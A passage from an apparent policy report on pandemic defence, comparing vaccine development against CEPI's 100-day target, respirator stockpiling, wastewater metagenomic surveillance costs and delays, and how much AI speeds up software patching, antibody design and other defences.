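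Testing took most of the year. A vaccine normally goes through small trials for safety and immune response, then a Phase 3 trial, in which researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who gets ill. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) gives the dates. Moderna had its first batch after 42 days and vaccinated its first volunteer about three weeks later. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech both began Phase 3 on 27 July 2020. Pfizer enrolled more than 44,000 people at 153 sites. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the genome came out.

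Companies saved time by carrying out steps at the same time that they would normally do in sequence. AstraZeneca signed production agreements in April 2020 and began commercial-scale manufacture early that summer, before it knew whether the vaccine worked. CEPI estimates that developers also cut the time spent waiting between steps, for example on handovers and committee reviews, from about 12 months to less than three weeks.

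Bulk production depends on the type of vaccine. For an mRNA vaccine, enzymes copy the genetic instructions from a DNA template, and workers then enclose the copies in tiny fat particles. For a viral-vector vaccine such as AstraZeneca's, workers grow a harmless carrier virus in tanks of living cells. Either way, a factory then has to fill sterile vials, inspect them and test each batch. Delivery can also be difficult. Pfizer's vaccine at first had to be stored at around −70°C.

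For much of the world, getting a COVID-19 vaccine took longer than developing it. Britain gave the first dose outside a trial on 8 December 2020, and Israel had given at least one dose to half its population by late February 2021. A year after Britain's first dose, about 56% of the world's people had received one, but the share in low-income countries was below 10%. More than 90 countries missed WHO's target of 40% coverage by the end of 2021, and over 40 didn't reach even 20% (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, 2024). Rich countries had bought most of the early doses, and export bans held up others. In March 2023, less than half of Africa's population was fully vaccinated (Africanews, *BioNTech mobile mRNA vaccine labs reach Rwanda*, 2023), although by then weak demand was also a reason.

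### What has to be ready on day 100

In 2021, CEPI proposed the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 and G20 have since endorsed. It aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The mission also covers an approved rapid test and a first drug treatment. The vaccine target can be met before anyone outside a trial has been vaccinated, and CEPI expects production to be the main limit after day 100.

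CEPI's 100-day plan allows about 30 days to adapt a prototype vaccine and make trial doses, 60 days to test it and 10 days to authorise it. Changing the evidence that regulators require would save the most time. CEPI calculated that even with the best practices of 2020 combined, the process would take 250 to 300 days if regulators waited for Phase 3 results. To meet the 100-day target, regulators would have to authorise the vaccine based on the immune response it produces, at first only for the people at highest risk, while the Phase 3 trial continued.

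China authorised Sinopharm's vaccine for emergency use without Phase 3 results on 22 July 2020, after 193 days. CEPI says that such early approvals caused no evident harm. But an immune response is good evidence that a vaccine works only if scientists know what level protects people, and for a new virus they may not. Authorising a vaccine before Phase 3 results loses less safety information than one might expect, because even a Phase 3 trial that vaccinates 22,000 people would probably miss a side effect as rare as the nerve disorder caused by the 1976 swine flu vaccine.

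In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the mission, concluded that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Its annual *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) found that only three vaccine candidates for its priority diseases had moved up a trial phase since the previous edition. Research funding for those diseases, excluding COVID-19 and two newly added viruses, fell by 29% in the 2024 financial year, with the steepest cuts to drug research. That was before the United States cancelled a group of mRNA projects in 2025.

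### The Bundibugyo outbreak

A real outbreak then tested the mission. On 17 May 2026, WHO declared an international emergency over the spread of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the best-known Ebola virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. No approved vaccine existed, but researchers had worked on the virus's relatives for over a decade. The Serum Institute of India made trial doses of an Oxford University vaccine two weeks after receiving the materials, and IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* dates the first injection to 24 July.

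On day 100, two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus were in Phase 1 and none was authorised. The first entered an efficacy trial on 30 November, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

| Milestone | Fastest COVID-19 vaccine, days after genome | CEPI's plan, days after recognition | Bundibugyo vaccine, days after emergency declared |
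|---|---|---|---|
| First volunteer vaccinated | 65 | About 30 | 68 |
| Efficacy trial begins | 138 | Can report after authorisation | 197 |
| First authorisation based on Phase 3 results, or on immune response in CEPI's plan | 326 | 100 | None by day 197 |

WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency 19 days after the genome was published, so the Bundibugyo vaccine was slower at every stage when both are measured from the same starting point. But *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) puts the first injection at 80 days after the first case was reported to WHO, less than half the time it took in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

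The Serum Institute made about 620,000 doses, so a shortage of doses doesn't explain the wait. Lurie and Kelland, who work for CEPI, describe a $128 million funding gap that threatened the late-stage trials, and contact tracing too weak to support a vaccination campaign. Laboratories had the survivors' blood samples they needed to measure immune responses, but CEPI says they lost time arranging to move the samples across borders. A government could have settled agreements for moving samples years earlier at almost no cost.

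Ervebo, a vaccine already licensed against the better-known Ebola virus, was the first product to enter the efficacy trial. WHO's advisers had decided in May not to prioritise it, but they changed their minds on 31 July because new data suggested that it might also protect against Bundibugyo, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026). The trial began giving it in October.

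Existing drugs also tend to arrive first. In June 2020, 157 days after the virus's genome was published, a British trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that hospitals already stocked, reduced deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. US regulators authorised the first antibody drug designed for the virus that November and Pfizer's antiviral pill in December 2021. For Bundibugyo, a trial of an antibody and the older antiviral remdesivir had enrolled 200 patients within 14 weeks, faster than any earlier randomised trial of Ebola treatments, but it had no result by day 100.

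### How far an outbreak can grow in 100 days

If *N*₀ people are infected at the start and the number doubles every *T* days, then after *t* days it is

*N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

If infections double every five days, they double 20 times in 100 days, growing about a millionfold. An outbreak that starts with 100 infections would reach 105 million, ignoring the slowdown as people become immune. A vaccine authorised on day 100 would take about two weeks to protect the first person to receive it, and infections could grow another sevenfold in that time.

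If distancing, masks and cleaner air stretch the doubling time to ten days, the same 100 infections become about 102,000 by day 100. At twenty days, they become 3,200. A vaccine that meets the target is useful in both cases, but nearly useless if nothing slows the spread, at least for the first wave. Without that slowing, every five days earlier that the outbreak is noticed also halves its size on day 100.

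Barnsley and colleagues estimated how many COVID-19 deaths a 100-day vaccine would have prevented. Using a model fitted to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China, they simulated vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 232 days earlier than it actually did. The vaccine would have prevented another 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021 if governments had kept the same restrictions at the same times, or 5.76 million if they had used it to lift restrictions sooner. Even the larger figure depends on the lockdowns of spring 2020 having held infections down until the vaccine arrived.

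The model assumes that each country starts vaccinating on day 100 and vaccinates people as fast as it later did. This is optimistic about supply, because factories would also have needed to build up production 232 days earlier. In the model, removing shortages and strengthening health systems raised the number of deaths prevented to 11.01 million. CEPI helped fund the study, so the headline number calls for some caution, but the 2021 record makes it plausible that better production and delivery would save millions more lives.

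### What a vaccine plant needs

A plant needs specialised equipment, such as mixing systems, bioreactors and sterile filling lines, and people who have used it before. A regulator has to inspect the site and approve each product made there, usually after the plant has produced several consistent batches. The owner also needs regular orders between pandemics to cover these costs.

Converting an existing plant is much faster than building a new one. BioNTech agreed to buy a working Novartis factory in Marburg, Germany, in September 2020, along with its experienced staff. It was making mRNA there by February 2021 and had European approval in March. Moderna's new plant in Melbourne took about two years to build, not counting the time for licensing.

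BioNTech's African project has taken longer. The company signed an agreement with Rwanda in 2021 and started construction in Kigali in 2022 (AZERTAC, *BioNTech inaugurates 1st manufacturing plant for mRNA vaccines in Africa*). It planned to use factory modules built into shipping containers, which should have been quick to install. The containers arrived in March 2023, and the company then expected to need at least 12 more months to start making doses. It unveiled the $150 million site that December (Jerving, 2023, *BioNTech unveils its first mRNA manufacturing facility in Africa*). In October 2025, four years after the agreement, Pharma Manufacturing's *BioNTech to build Africa’s first commercial mRNA vaccine facility* (2025) still described construction as under way.

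The plant's planned capacity is up to 100 million doses a year. At that rate, it would take 12 years to make one dose for each of Africa's 1.2 billion people (Africanews's figure). The Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI, 2026) surveyed 27 African vaccine manufacturers in early 2026 and found that six had built facilities and were taking over a production process from another company. It expects eleven African-made vaccines to reach the continent's market within five years. The Access to Medicine Foundation says the fastest way to expand is to fill vials with vaccine made elsewhere. That gives a country trained staff and a licensed filling line, but in a pandemic the country would still depend on others to export the bulk vaccine.

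Orders are the hardest part to sustain. In 2022, Moderna agreed with Kenya to build a plant that would make up to 500 million vaccine doses a year. Moderna paused the project in 2024, saying it had received no African orders for its COVID-19 vaccine since 2022.

### Why idle plants decay

If a government paid for a plant and left it idle until the next pandemic, the plant would probably not work when needed. Staff leave or forget procedures they never use. Seals, sensors and stored ingredients age. Suppliers find other customers, and the regulator's last inspection goes out of date.

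In 2012, the United States began paying Emergent BioSolutions to keep a factory in Baltimore available for emergencies. The factory had done little large-scale commercial production when the government called on it in 2020. Workers contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, ruining up to 15 million doses, and US inspectors found that staff were poorly trained. Production stopped for months in 2021.

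CEPI's alternative is to keep plants "warm", meaning ready to switch products within days or weeks. The simplest way is to have them make something people buy every year. The Serum Institute could produce Bundibugyo doses in two weeks partly because it is one of the world's largest makers of routine vaccines and had already used the same Oxford technology for COVID-19 and Rift Valley fever. BioNTech made its first COVID-19 vaccine batches in a facility it had set up for experimental cancer treatments.

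But a warm plant has to interrupt its normal work to respond. If it makes measles vaccine, someone has to decide whether children should wait for their doses. Governments can reduce this problem by paying for some spare production lines alongside the routine ones, so that the same staff can run them for a few weeks each year. This costs more than an ordinary factory, but it keeps the staff's skills in use.

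### Respirators can be ready on the first day

Respirators can be used immediately if they are already stored where people need them. A respirator is a mask that seals against the face and filters the air its wearer breathes in. The American N95 standard requires a filter to stop at least 95% of very fine test particles, and US workplace rules assume that a properly fitted half-face respirator cuts the contaminants its wearer inhales to a tenth. A surgical mask fits more loosely, so air leaks in around the edges. Because a respirator filters particles whatever they contain, it should work even against a new engineered virus.

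Few governments had enough masks in 2020. US officials estimated that health workers could need 3.5 billion N95s in a severe pandemic, but the national stockpile held about 12 million, or 0.3% of that. The government had never replaced most of the N95s it distributed from the stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic.

Mask factories then increased output much faster than any vaccine plant could have. China's daily production of masks of all kinds rose twelvefold during February 2020, to 116 million, though only 1.7 million were N95-type respirators. The American company 3M doubled its worldwide output of respirators within about two months, to a rate of 1.1 billion a year. It could do this because it had kept spare machines since the SARS outbreak of 2003. Further increases were slower because the filter material is made on large specialised machines that take months to build and install.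 3M made about two billion respirators in 2020, well short of the estimate for the United States alone.

Reusable respirators reduce the number of masks needed. An *elastomeric* respirator has a rubber or silicone facepiece that the wearer can clean, with filters that screw or clip on. A hospital network in Pittsburgh gave them to its staff in 2020 and cut its use of disposable N95s by about 95% within a month. Elastomeric respirators muffle speech, however, and someone has to organise their cleaning.

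Kevin Esvelt of MIT proposed in 2022 that governments provide highly protective equipment to every essential worker, so that food, water, electricity, policing and medical care would continue even during a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19. Everyone else could then stay at home until a vaccine or another defence was ready. The table compares disposable and reusable respirators as ways of supplying 50 million workers for 100 days. It assumes that a disposable respirator costs $1 and lasts one day, and that a reusable one costs $40 including spare filters. The number of workers is an illustrative figure for a country the size of the United States.

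| | Disposable N95 | Reusable elastomeric |
|---|---|---|
| Number needed | 5 billion | 50 million, plus filters |
| Purchase cost | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Typical shelf life | 5 years | About 10 years for the facepiece, often less for filters |
| Purchase cost per year of storage | $1 billion | About $200 million, or more if filters need replacing sooner |

If the pandemic lasted a year instead of 100 days, a stockpile of disposable masks would have to be more than three times as large, while a reusable stockpile would mainly need more filters. Reusable masks would also take up less storage space. Either stockpile would cost little compared with the trillions lost to COVID-19, and a government could hand out the masks in advance so that people would have them even if supply chains broke down.

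The evidence that respirators prevent infection in practice is weaker than the laboratory evidence. In a trial of about 1,000 health workers published in 2022, 9.3% of those told to wear N95s for routine care caught COVID-19, compared with 10.5% of those told to wear surgical masks, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. Participants could also catch the virus at home or in the canteen, where they weren't wearing either. Workers facing a much deadlier virus would have more reason to keep their respirators on, but they would still need somewhere safe to eat, drink and sleep. Each worker needs a respirator that fits, and a tester takes about 20 minutes to check the fit. For 50 million workers, that is nearly 17 million hours of testing, so most of it would have to happen before an outbreak.

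## How quickly can disease surveillance be rolled out?

Disease surveillance determines how soon the response to an outbreak can start. Stockpiled respirators protect nobody until someone tells people to wear them, and CEPI's 100-day vaccine plan starts only when somebody recognises an outbreak. Surveillance doesn't make anyone harder to infect, so it counts as hardening only if it finds an outbreak early enough to change the response.

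The United States took a little over two years to build a wastewater testing network that covers nearly half its people. But that network tests only for pathogens on a list. Sequencing that could reveal an unexpected virus, natural or engineered, is still done at only a few dozen American sites.

### Three ways to notice an outbreak

Most countries rely mainly on reports from clinics, which come only after people get ill enough to see a doctor. Suppose a new virus puts one in 50 infected people in hospital two weeks after they catch it, and doctors become suspicious after ten such patients. About 500 people had caught the virus two weeks earlier, and if infections double every five days, the total is now about 3,500. In the flu season, ten unexplained cases of pneumonia spread over several hospitals might not make anyone suspicious.

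People shed genetic material from many viruses in their stool, so one wastewater sample from a treatment plant can cover a whole city, including people who have no symptoms or don't seek care. In Houston, wastewater testing detected measles before doctors reported any cases, according to *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026). Usually, plant operators collect untreated sewage and a laboratory tests it with PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic code until there is enough to measure (Yoder, Fehrenbach and colleagues, 2026, *Building National Wastewater Surveillance for Infectious Diseases in the United States*).

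PCR is cheap, fast and sensitive, but wastewater testing can still miss single infections. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Shafer, 2026) reports that wastewater testing caught one of two unrelated measles cases in Wisconsin in February 2026. The bigger limitation is that a PCR test finds only what its designers chose to look for.

*Metagenomic sequencing* reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can in principle find a pathogen nobody was looking for. But *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) reports that only about one in 10,000 sequences from municipal wastewater comes from a human virus. Most come from bacteria, many of which live in the sewer. *Hybrid capture* is a compromise in which the laboratory uses molecular probes to pull out material from a fixed panel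 of viruses before sequencing.

### From pilot to national coverage

The CDC launched its National Wastewater Surveillance System in September 2020 to track COVID-19. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system grew from 295 sites covering about 12% of the population at the start to more than 1,500 sites covering about 47% by the end of 2022.

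Wastewater monitoring coverage has not grown since. It was about 45% of the population in 2024, and The Gentle Light's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease monitoring* gives a more recent figure of 147 million people, or about 43%. The first half of the population was easier to cover because a few large treatment plants serve a whole city. Roughly a fifth of American homes use septic tanks, so wastewater monitoring cannot cover them.

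CDC can add a new target to the network much faster than it could build the network. When avian influenza spread among dairy cattle in 2024, the number of sites testing for the H5 subtype rose from 25 to 551 within a year. A government that already has the sites, couriers and laboratories could therefore respond to a specific warning within the months that an adaptation buffer provides, but one starting from nothing probably could not.

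CDC's programme for sampling air travellers began in 2021. Arriving passengers volunteer a nasal swab, and staff pool 5 to 25 swabs for a single test. CDC's *Traveler-based SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance Overview* shows that the swabs reach a laboratory for PCR by the second day and that any positives are then sequenced. The programme also tests aircraft wastewater. It covered four airports in its first winter and added Chicago and Miami in 2024. CDC (2026) announced the programme's millionth volunteer in January 2026. Volunteers made up well under 1% of the people who flew into the country over those years, but a small sample can still reveal a virus that many travellers carry.

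Britain has concentrated on metagenomics in hospitals. A pilot at St Thomas' Hospital in London sequenced samples from patients with severe respiratory infections and aimed to match each patient with the right treatment within six hours. The UK government's *UK to create world-first early warning system for pandemics* announced in November 2024 that the programme would grow from 10 NHS sites to up to 30. In early 2025, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) launched a companion pilot, mSCAPE, to pool metagenomic data from hospitals and universities and look for outbreaks.

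| Programme | Early stage | Expansion | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wastewater, mainly PCR | 295 sites, 12% of population (2020) | Over 1,500 sites, 47% (2022) | About 1,300 to 1,500 sites, 43% |
| US air travellers | Four airports (winter 2021–22) | Chicago and Miami added (2024) | Over one million volunteers since 2021 |
| UK hospital metagenomics | One hospital, then 10 sites (2024) | Up to 30 sites announced (2024) | Contracts for a 30-site pilot |
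| US wastewater metagenomics (CASPER) | First samples (December 2023) | 1,206 samples by December 2025 | 27 sites in the published data |

*Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes data from CASPER, a coalition of American laboratories. The research group Lungfish (2026) reports weekly sequencing at 30 sites in 11 states. Even if none of these sites overlap, there are less than 5% as many as in the PCR network.

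### What determines the time to detection

The time from the first infections to an alarm depends on how often someone takes a sample, how much of the virus it contains, how deeply the laboratory sequences it, and how long the results take. Sequencing depth is the number of *reads*, or short stretches of genetic code, that the machine produces.

The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a research group now called SecureBio Detection, has worked out how depth affects the timing. Suppose an alarm requires *K* reads from the virus, added up over all samples so far. If a share *w* of the population catches the virus in a given week, a fraction *Bw* of that week's reads will come from it, where *B* depends on the virus and the laboratory's methods. With *n* reads a week, the total number of viral reads is *nBc* by the time a share *c* of the population has caught the virus. The laboratory therefore needs

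*n* = *K* / (*Bc*)

Catching an outbreak when it is a hundredth of the size takes a hundred times as many reads.

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated *B* in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* by comparing published wastewater data with infection rates at the time. In their most favourable dataset for the COVID-19 virus, *B* is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. At that value, an alarm set at 100 reads of the virus requires sequencing about 420 million reads a week to go off before 1% of people have caught the virus, and about 42 billion to go off before 0.01% have.

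In a city of one million, the deeper sequencing would detect an outbreak after 100 infections instead of 10,000. That hundredfold difference is 6.6 doublings, so if infections double every five days, detection comes 33 days sooner. By Grimm and colleagues' estimates, the deeper sequencing raises the site's annual cost from $144,000 to $1.98 million, or about $2 per resident. A thousand such sites would cost about $2 billion a year, so a country would probably have to choose a few well-connected cities.

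The estimates vary enormously between datasets, as the table of yearly costs for one site shows.

| Virus and method | Alarm before 1% have caught it | Alarm before 0.01% have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus-like, untargeted | $52,000 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| COVID-like, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| COVID-like, hybrid capture | $69,000 to $101,000 | $69,000 to $287,000 |

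Norovirus infects the gut, so more of it ends up in sewage and it is cheaper to find. Differences in sewers and laboratory methods probably explain much of the remaining variation in cost. Hybrid capture costs far less than untargeted sequencing for finding a respiratory virus early, but it works only if the virus is on the panel or closely resembles one that is. PCR is even cheaper for any single known virus.

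Worryingly, a system that works for a COVID-like virus could still be poor at finding a flu-like one. Grimm and colleagues found no influenza A reads in any of the untargeted samples, and found them in only 13 of 266 hybrid-capture samples from one of the studies. Little influenza was circulating at the time, so these results don't prove that the method would miss a pandemic strain.

Aircraft wastewater may be better to monitor than municipal sewage. McLaren and colleagues compared pooled waste from Boston's airport with sewage from a nearby treatment plant and found that human viruses typically made up a 13 times larger share of the airport samples. McLaren estimates that if one person in 1,000 were infected, the sequencing needed to detect the COVID-19 virus would cost about $1,000 for a municipal sample and about $75 for an airport one. However, the comparison used four days of samples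 from one airport. Airport samples are also more likely to miss a rare infection because far fewer people contribute to them.

Adalja and colleagues give a lower price for municipal wastewater. A Houston programme does metagenomic testing for as little as $500 a sample. At that price, testing two samples a week would cost $52,000 a year per site, or $52 million for 1,000 sites. But we can't judge whether this is good value without knowing how early the tests would detect an outbreak. On McLaren's figures, $500 of sequencing would detect a COVID-like virus when about one person in 500 has it, or 2,000 people in a city of one million.

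That is only slightly better than the alert doctors did in the earlier example, noticing a severe virus at about 3,500 infections. Cheap metagenomics helps much more against a virus that spreads widely before it makes people seriously ill, as HIV did for years. Somebody also has to recognise that the reads come from something new. Adalja and colleagues say that there is still very little work on detecting entirely novel engineered threats in wastewater, and that most of it is privately funded.

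Reporting delays can cancel out some of the time gained by deep sequencing. The median American site sends two samples a week, so a newly detectable virus goes unsampled for just under two days on average. Mark-Carew and colleagues found that the median result then took seven days to reach CDC, down from 14 in 2022. In those seven days, infections that double every five days would grow 2.6-fold.

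### Where rollouts lose time

More than half of those seven days passed after the laboratory work was done. Samples typically took two to three days to get from collection to testing, and the results took another four days to reach CDC's database. Most health departments still uploaded their results by hand, and only ten had automated uploads by the end of 2024. Local officials can use their own results sooner, but anyone looking for a national pattern has to wait for the results to reach the database.

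Procurement has slowed the rollout in both Britain and the United States. In Britain, Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust's *Respiratory Metagenomics Expansion Programme* (2025) dates the first contract notices to December 2025, 13 months after ministers announced the expansion. A second contract, worth about £6.95 million, followed in February. In the United States, CDC awarded a new wastewater testing contract to Verily on 28 September 2026. Although Verily also held the old contract, CDC's *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026) warned of a gap in data from about 200 sites while sampling, testing and reporting restarted. The new contract also allows for metagenomic testing, according to Pennic's *Verily Health Awarded CDC Contract for National Wastewater Surveillance System* (2026).

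Data sharing depends mostly on which organisations have agreed to share with each other. Adalja and colleagues found that some airport programmes don't routinely pass their results to the nearest city, whose health department would have to contain an outbreak. Federal agencies don't always share data with one another either, and states differ in how much they send to the federal government. Adalja and colleagues call this a governance problem, not a technical one, and recommend common reporting standards and explicit targets for the time from sample to result and from result to action.

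Legal restrictions can stop a laboratory from testing even when it has the samples and the test. In early 2020, researchers in Seattle wanted to test a large collection of nasal swabs from a flu study for the new coronavirus. Officials objected that the participants had not agreed to this and that the laboratory was not certified to report results to patients. On 25 February, after weeks of asking, the team tested some swabs anyway and found a teenager who had caught the virus locally. Within days, regulators told them to stop. Metagenomics raises further legal questions because it also picks up human DNA and can detect dangerous pathogens that the laboratory may have to report.

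Laboratories also need people who can run and interpret the tests. CDC has given state health agencies more than $500 million for laboratories, data systems and trained staff, according to the National Environmental Health Association. Much of that was emergency money, and staff are harder to recruit and keep when their jobs may not exist next year.

The remaining obstacles are technical. Viral material makes up a tiny share of what is in sewage, untargeted sequencing usually takes several days, and a new virus is difficult to recognise in the data. Better laboratory methods and cheaper sequencing should reduce all three problems. Contracts, consent rules and data agreements won't improve on their own, but a government could settle them before an outbreak at little cost.

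### After the alarm

After surveillance detects an outbreak, the response still takes time. A city can isolate patients and hand out stored respirators within days of an alarm, while a new vaccine takes months. If officials wait for more certainty before acting, they can lose more time than the best surveillance system saves.

In the West African Ebola epidemic, the virus spread unnoticed in Guinea for about three months before a laboratory in France identified it in March 2014. WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March. Eight days later, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was spreading over an unprecedented area, but a WHO spokesman played down the warning, pointing out that there were still few cases. WHO had sent experts to the region, but it did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, 138 days after its first announcement. The epidemic eventually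 killed more than 11,000 people. Perfect surveillance could have raised the alarm at most three months earlier, which is less time than WHO took to declare an emergency after the alarm was raised.

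## Can AI speed up the defence itself?

AI has made it much faster to find software flaws and write fixes for them. It has done little to shorten vaccine trials, building work or the time officials take to respond to an alarm. People who worry less about open models often argue that defenders can keep pace because they have better models. That argument is partly true for software, but much less so for pandemics.

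### What a partial speed-up saves

Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work on a defence *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can share. If AI does 40% of the work ten times faster, the job takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the old time, a saving of 36%. Even infinitely fast AI would save only 40%. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives a more extreme example, in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a research project, so doing them a hundred times faster saves less than 5% of the total time.

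The table applies the formula to four defences, assuming a tenfold speed-up wherever AI or ordinary automation could plausibly help. The four months for surveying and designing a building refit are a guess, and the other durations come from the cases in earlier sections.

| Defence | Work that speeds up tenfold | Work that doesn't | Time now | Time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fix | Writing and releasing it (52 days) | Installing it (43 days) | 95 days | 48 days |
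| Wastewater result | Getting the data to CDC (4 days) | Transport and testing (3 days) | 7 days | 3.4 days |
| Refitted buildings | Surveys and design (4 months) | Procurement and construction (32 months) | 36 months | 32.4 months |
| First COVID-19 vaccine | Design (1.5 days) | Manufacture, trials, authorisation | 326 days | 325 days |

These figures are rough. For instance, the 52 and 43 days come from different sets of flaws in different years. The wastewater saving hardly requires AI, since some health departments already upload their results automatically.

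The formula also leaves out the extra work that AI can create for people. In the 40% example, the saving disappears if the remaining work takes 60% longer. Something like this happened to the volunteers who received thousands of reports from Mythos Preview. But AI can also remove work from the slow part, for example by sending a maintainer a tested fix instead of a description of the problem.

### Fixing software

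The clearest gains have come where companies repair their own code. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) describes a tool that scans a company's software and drafts fixes for its engineers to check and ship. Anthropic opened the tool to its business customers on 30 April 2026. Customers used it to make more than 2,100 fixes in three weeks, or about 100 a day, whereas the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned made about 100 known fixes a month. Anthropic hasn't said how many companies made the 2,100 fixes, so part of the difference may just be that more people were working on them.

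OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, a programme that gives defenders its models and security tools. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that its scanning tool, Codex Security, covered more than 30,000 codebases between March and June. The tool automatically classed over 500,000 findings as fixed, but human reviewers marked only about 70,000 as fixed. The larger number may include flaws that disappeared when somebody rewrote the code for another reason. OpenAI doesn't give the total number of findings, so outsiders can't work out what share led to a fix.

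The largest single run came in the autumn, when OpenAI used a pipeline of AI agents to find flaws in the Linux kernel, prove each one by exploiting it, and write a patch. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the run did this for 948 flaws, each of which would let somebody with limited access to a computer take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw according to Kovacs (2026) in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*.

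Linux has coped with this flood better than most open-source projects. Its recent releases each fixed nearly 2,000 catalogued flaws, up from about 500 for several years before, according to TechSpot (2026). Many of these flaws are minor, because the kernel's developers catalogue almost any fix that might affect security. AI seems to have helped fix flaws as well as find them. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that one part of the kernel received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. Companies pay most of the people who work on Linux, so a two-person project is unlikely to do as well.

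The best public measurements of how often maintainers accept AI-written code are from 2025 and already seem dated. Miku Watanabe and colleagues examined 567 changes that programmers had made with Claude Code and submitted to open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of similar changes written by people, and just over half of the accepted AI changes needed no revision. Most of the AI changes were not security fixes, and a programmer had chosen to submit each one, so the figure is weak evidence about patches that a pipeline produces by the hundred. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA that August, fully automatic systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and correctly fixed 43, at about $152 per task. The organisers judged those fixes, and no maintainer had to support them afterwards.

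OpenAI's Patch the Planet project suggests that the newer models still need a lot of human checking. More than 30 open-source projects signed up, including curl and Python. *Patch the Planet* explains that engineers from the security company Trail of Bits reviewed every finding by hand before a maintainer saw it, because the models produced many false alarms. The engineers also removed duplicates, corrected severity ratings and wrote patches in each project's preferred style. The first five days turned up hundreds of issues and led to dozens of accepted patches. Review got faster, mainly because OpenAI paid experts to do work that volunteers would otherwise have done.

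### Designing vaccines and antibodies

AI now designs antibodies much faster than laboratories used to find them. In June 2025, the company Chai Discovery reported on a model that had designed antibodies for 52 targets. The company tested up to 20 designs per target, and for half of the targets at least one design bound. Designing and testing took about two weeks. A month later, *Nature* published an experiment in which AI agents, supervised by Stanford researchers, designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the COVID-19 virus. Two bound to recent variants better than the nanobodies they were based on.

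An antibody that binds its target in a test tube still has to be tested in people. In late 2025, Generate:Biomedicines began Phase 3 trials of an asthma antibody that it had engineered with AI, planning to treat about 1,600 patients for a year, a period that better software cannot shorten.

For vaccines, AI will probably help more by improving the candidates than by designing them sooner. CureVac's first COVID-19 vaccine was only about 48% effective in its 2021 trial, and the company had to abandon it. If a failure like that delayed a country's vaccine by 12 months, better design that raised the first candidate's chance of success from 50% to 70% would cut the expected delay by 2.4 months. Moderna's vaccine took 36 hours to design, so faster design could not have saved more than that. Researchers can also do much of this design work before an outbreak, by preparing prototypes for each family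 of viruses.

AI can help with disease surveillance too. In January 2025, a group that included the Nucleic Acid Observatory released METAGENE-1, a model trained on genetic material from wastewater and intended to help analysts detect pathogens. This shortens the analysis, but somebody still has to collect the sample, send it to a laboratory and act on the result.

A survey of scientists supports this. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, or about 16% of a 45-hour week. But they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and the paper concludes that the bottleneck has moved to experiments and validation. Most of the team work for Google, which sells AI, so they had no obvious reason to play down its benefits. OpenAI's data show where the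 time savings come from. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that over half of the average academic scientist's research messages to ChatGPT were for reading and writing, which were not what held up the COVID-19 vaccines.

Money and engineering can speed up the physical stages as well. Blekhman describes a San Francisco startup, Capable, whose laboratory can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the platform's six parts designs drugs with AI. The company also had to build fast synthesis, quality control, cell testing and mouse testing. Human trials are harder to shorten, because volunteers need weeks to develop an immune response and rare side effects show up only in large groups. Authorising vaccines before Phase 3 results, as CEPI proposes, would save more time at this stage than AI could.

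### What the defenders' lead is worth

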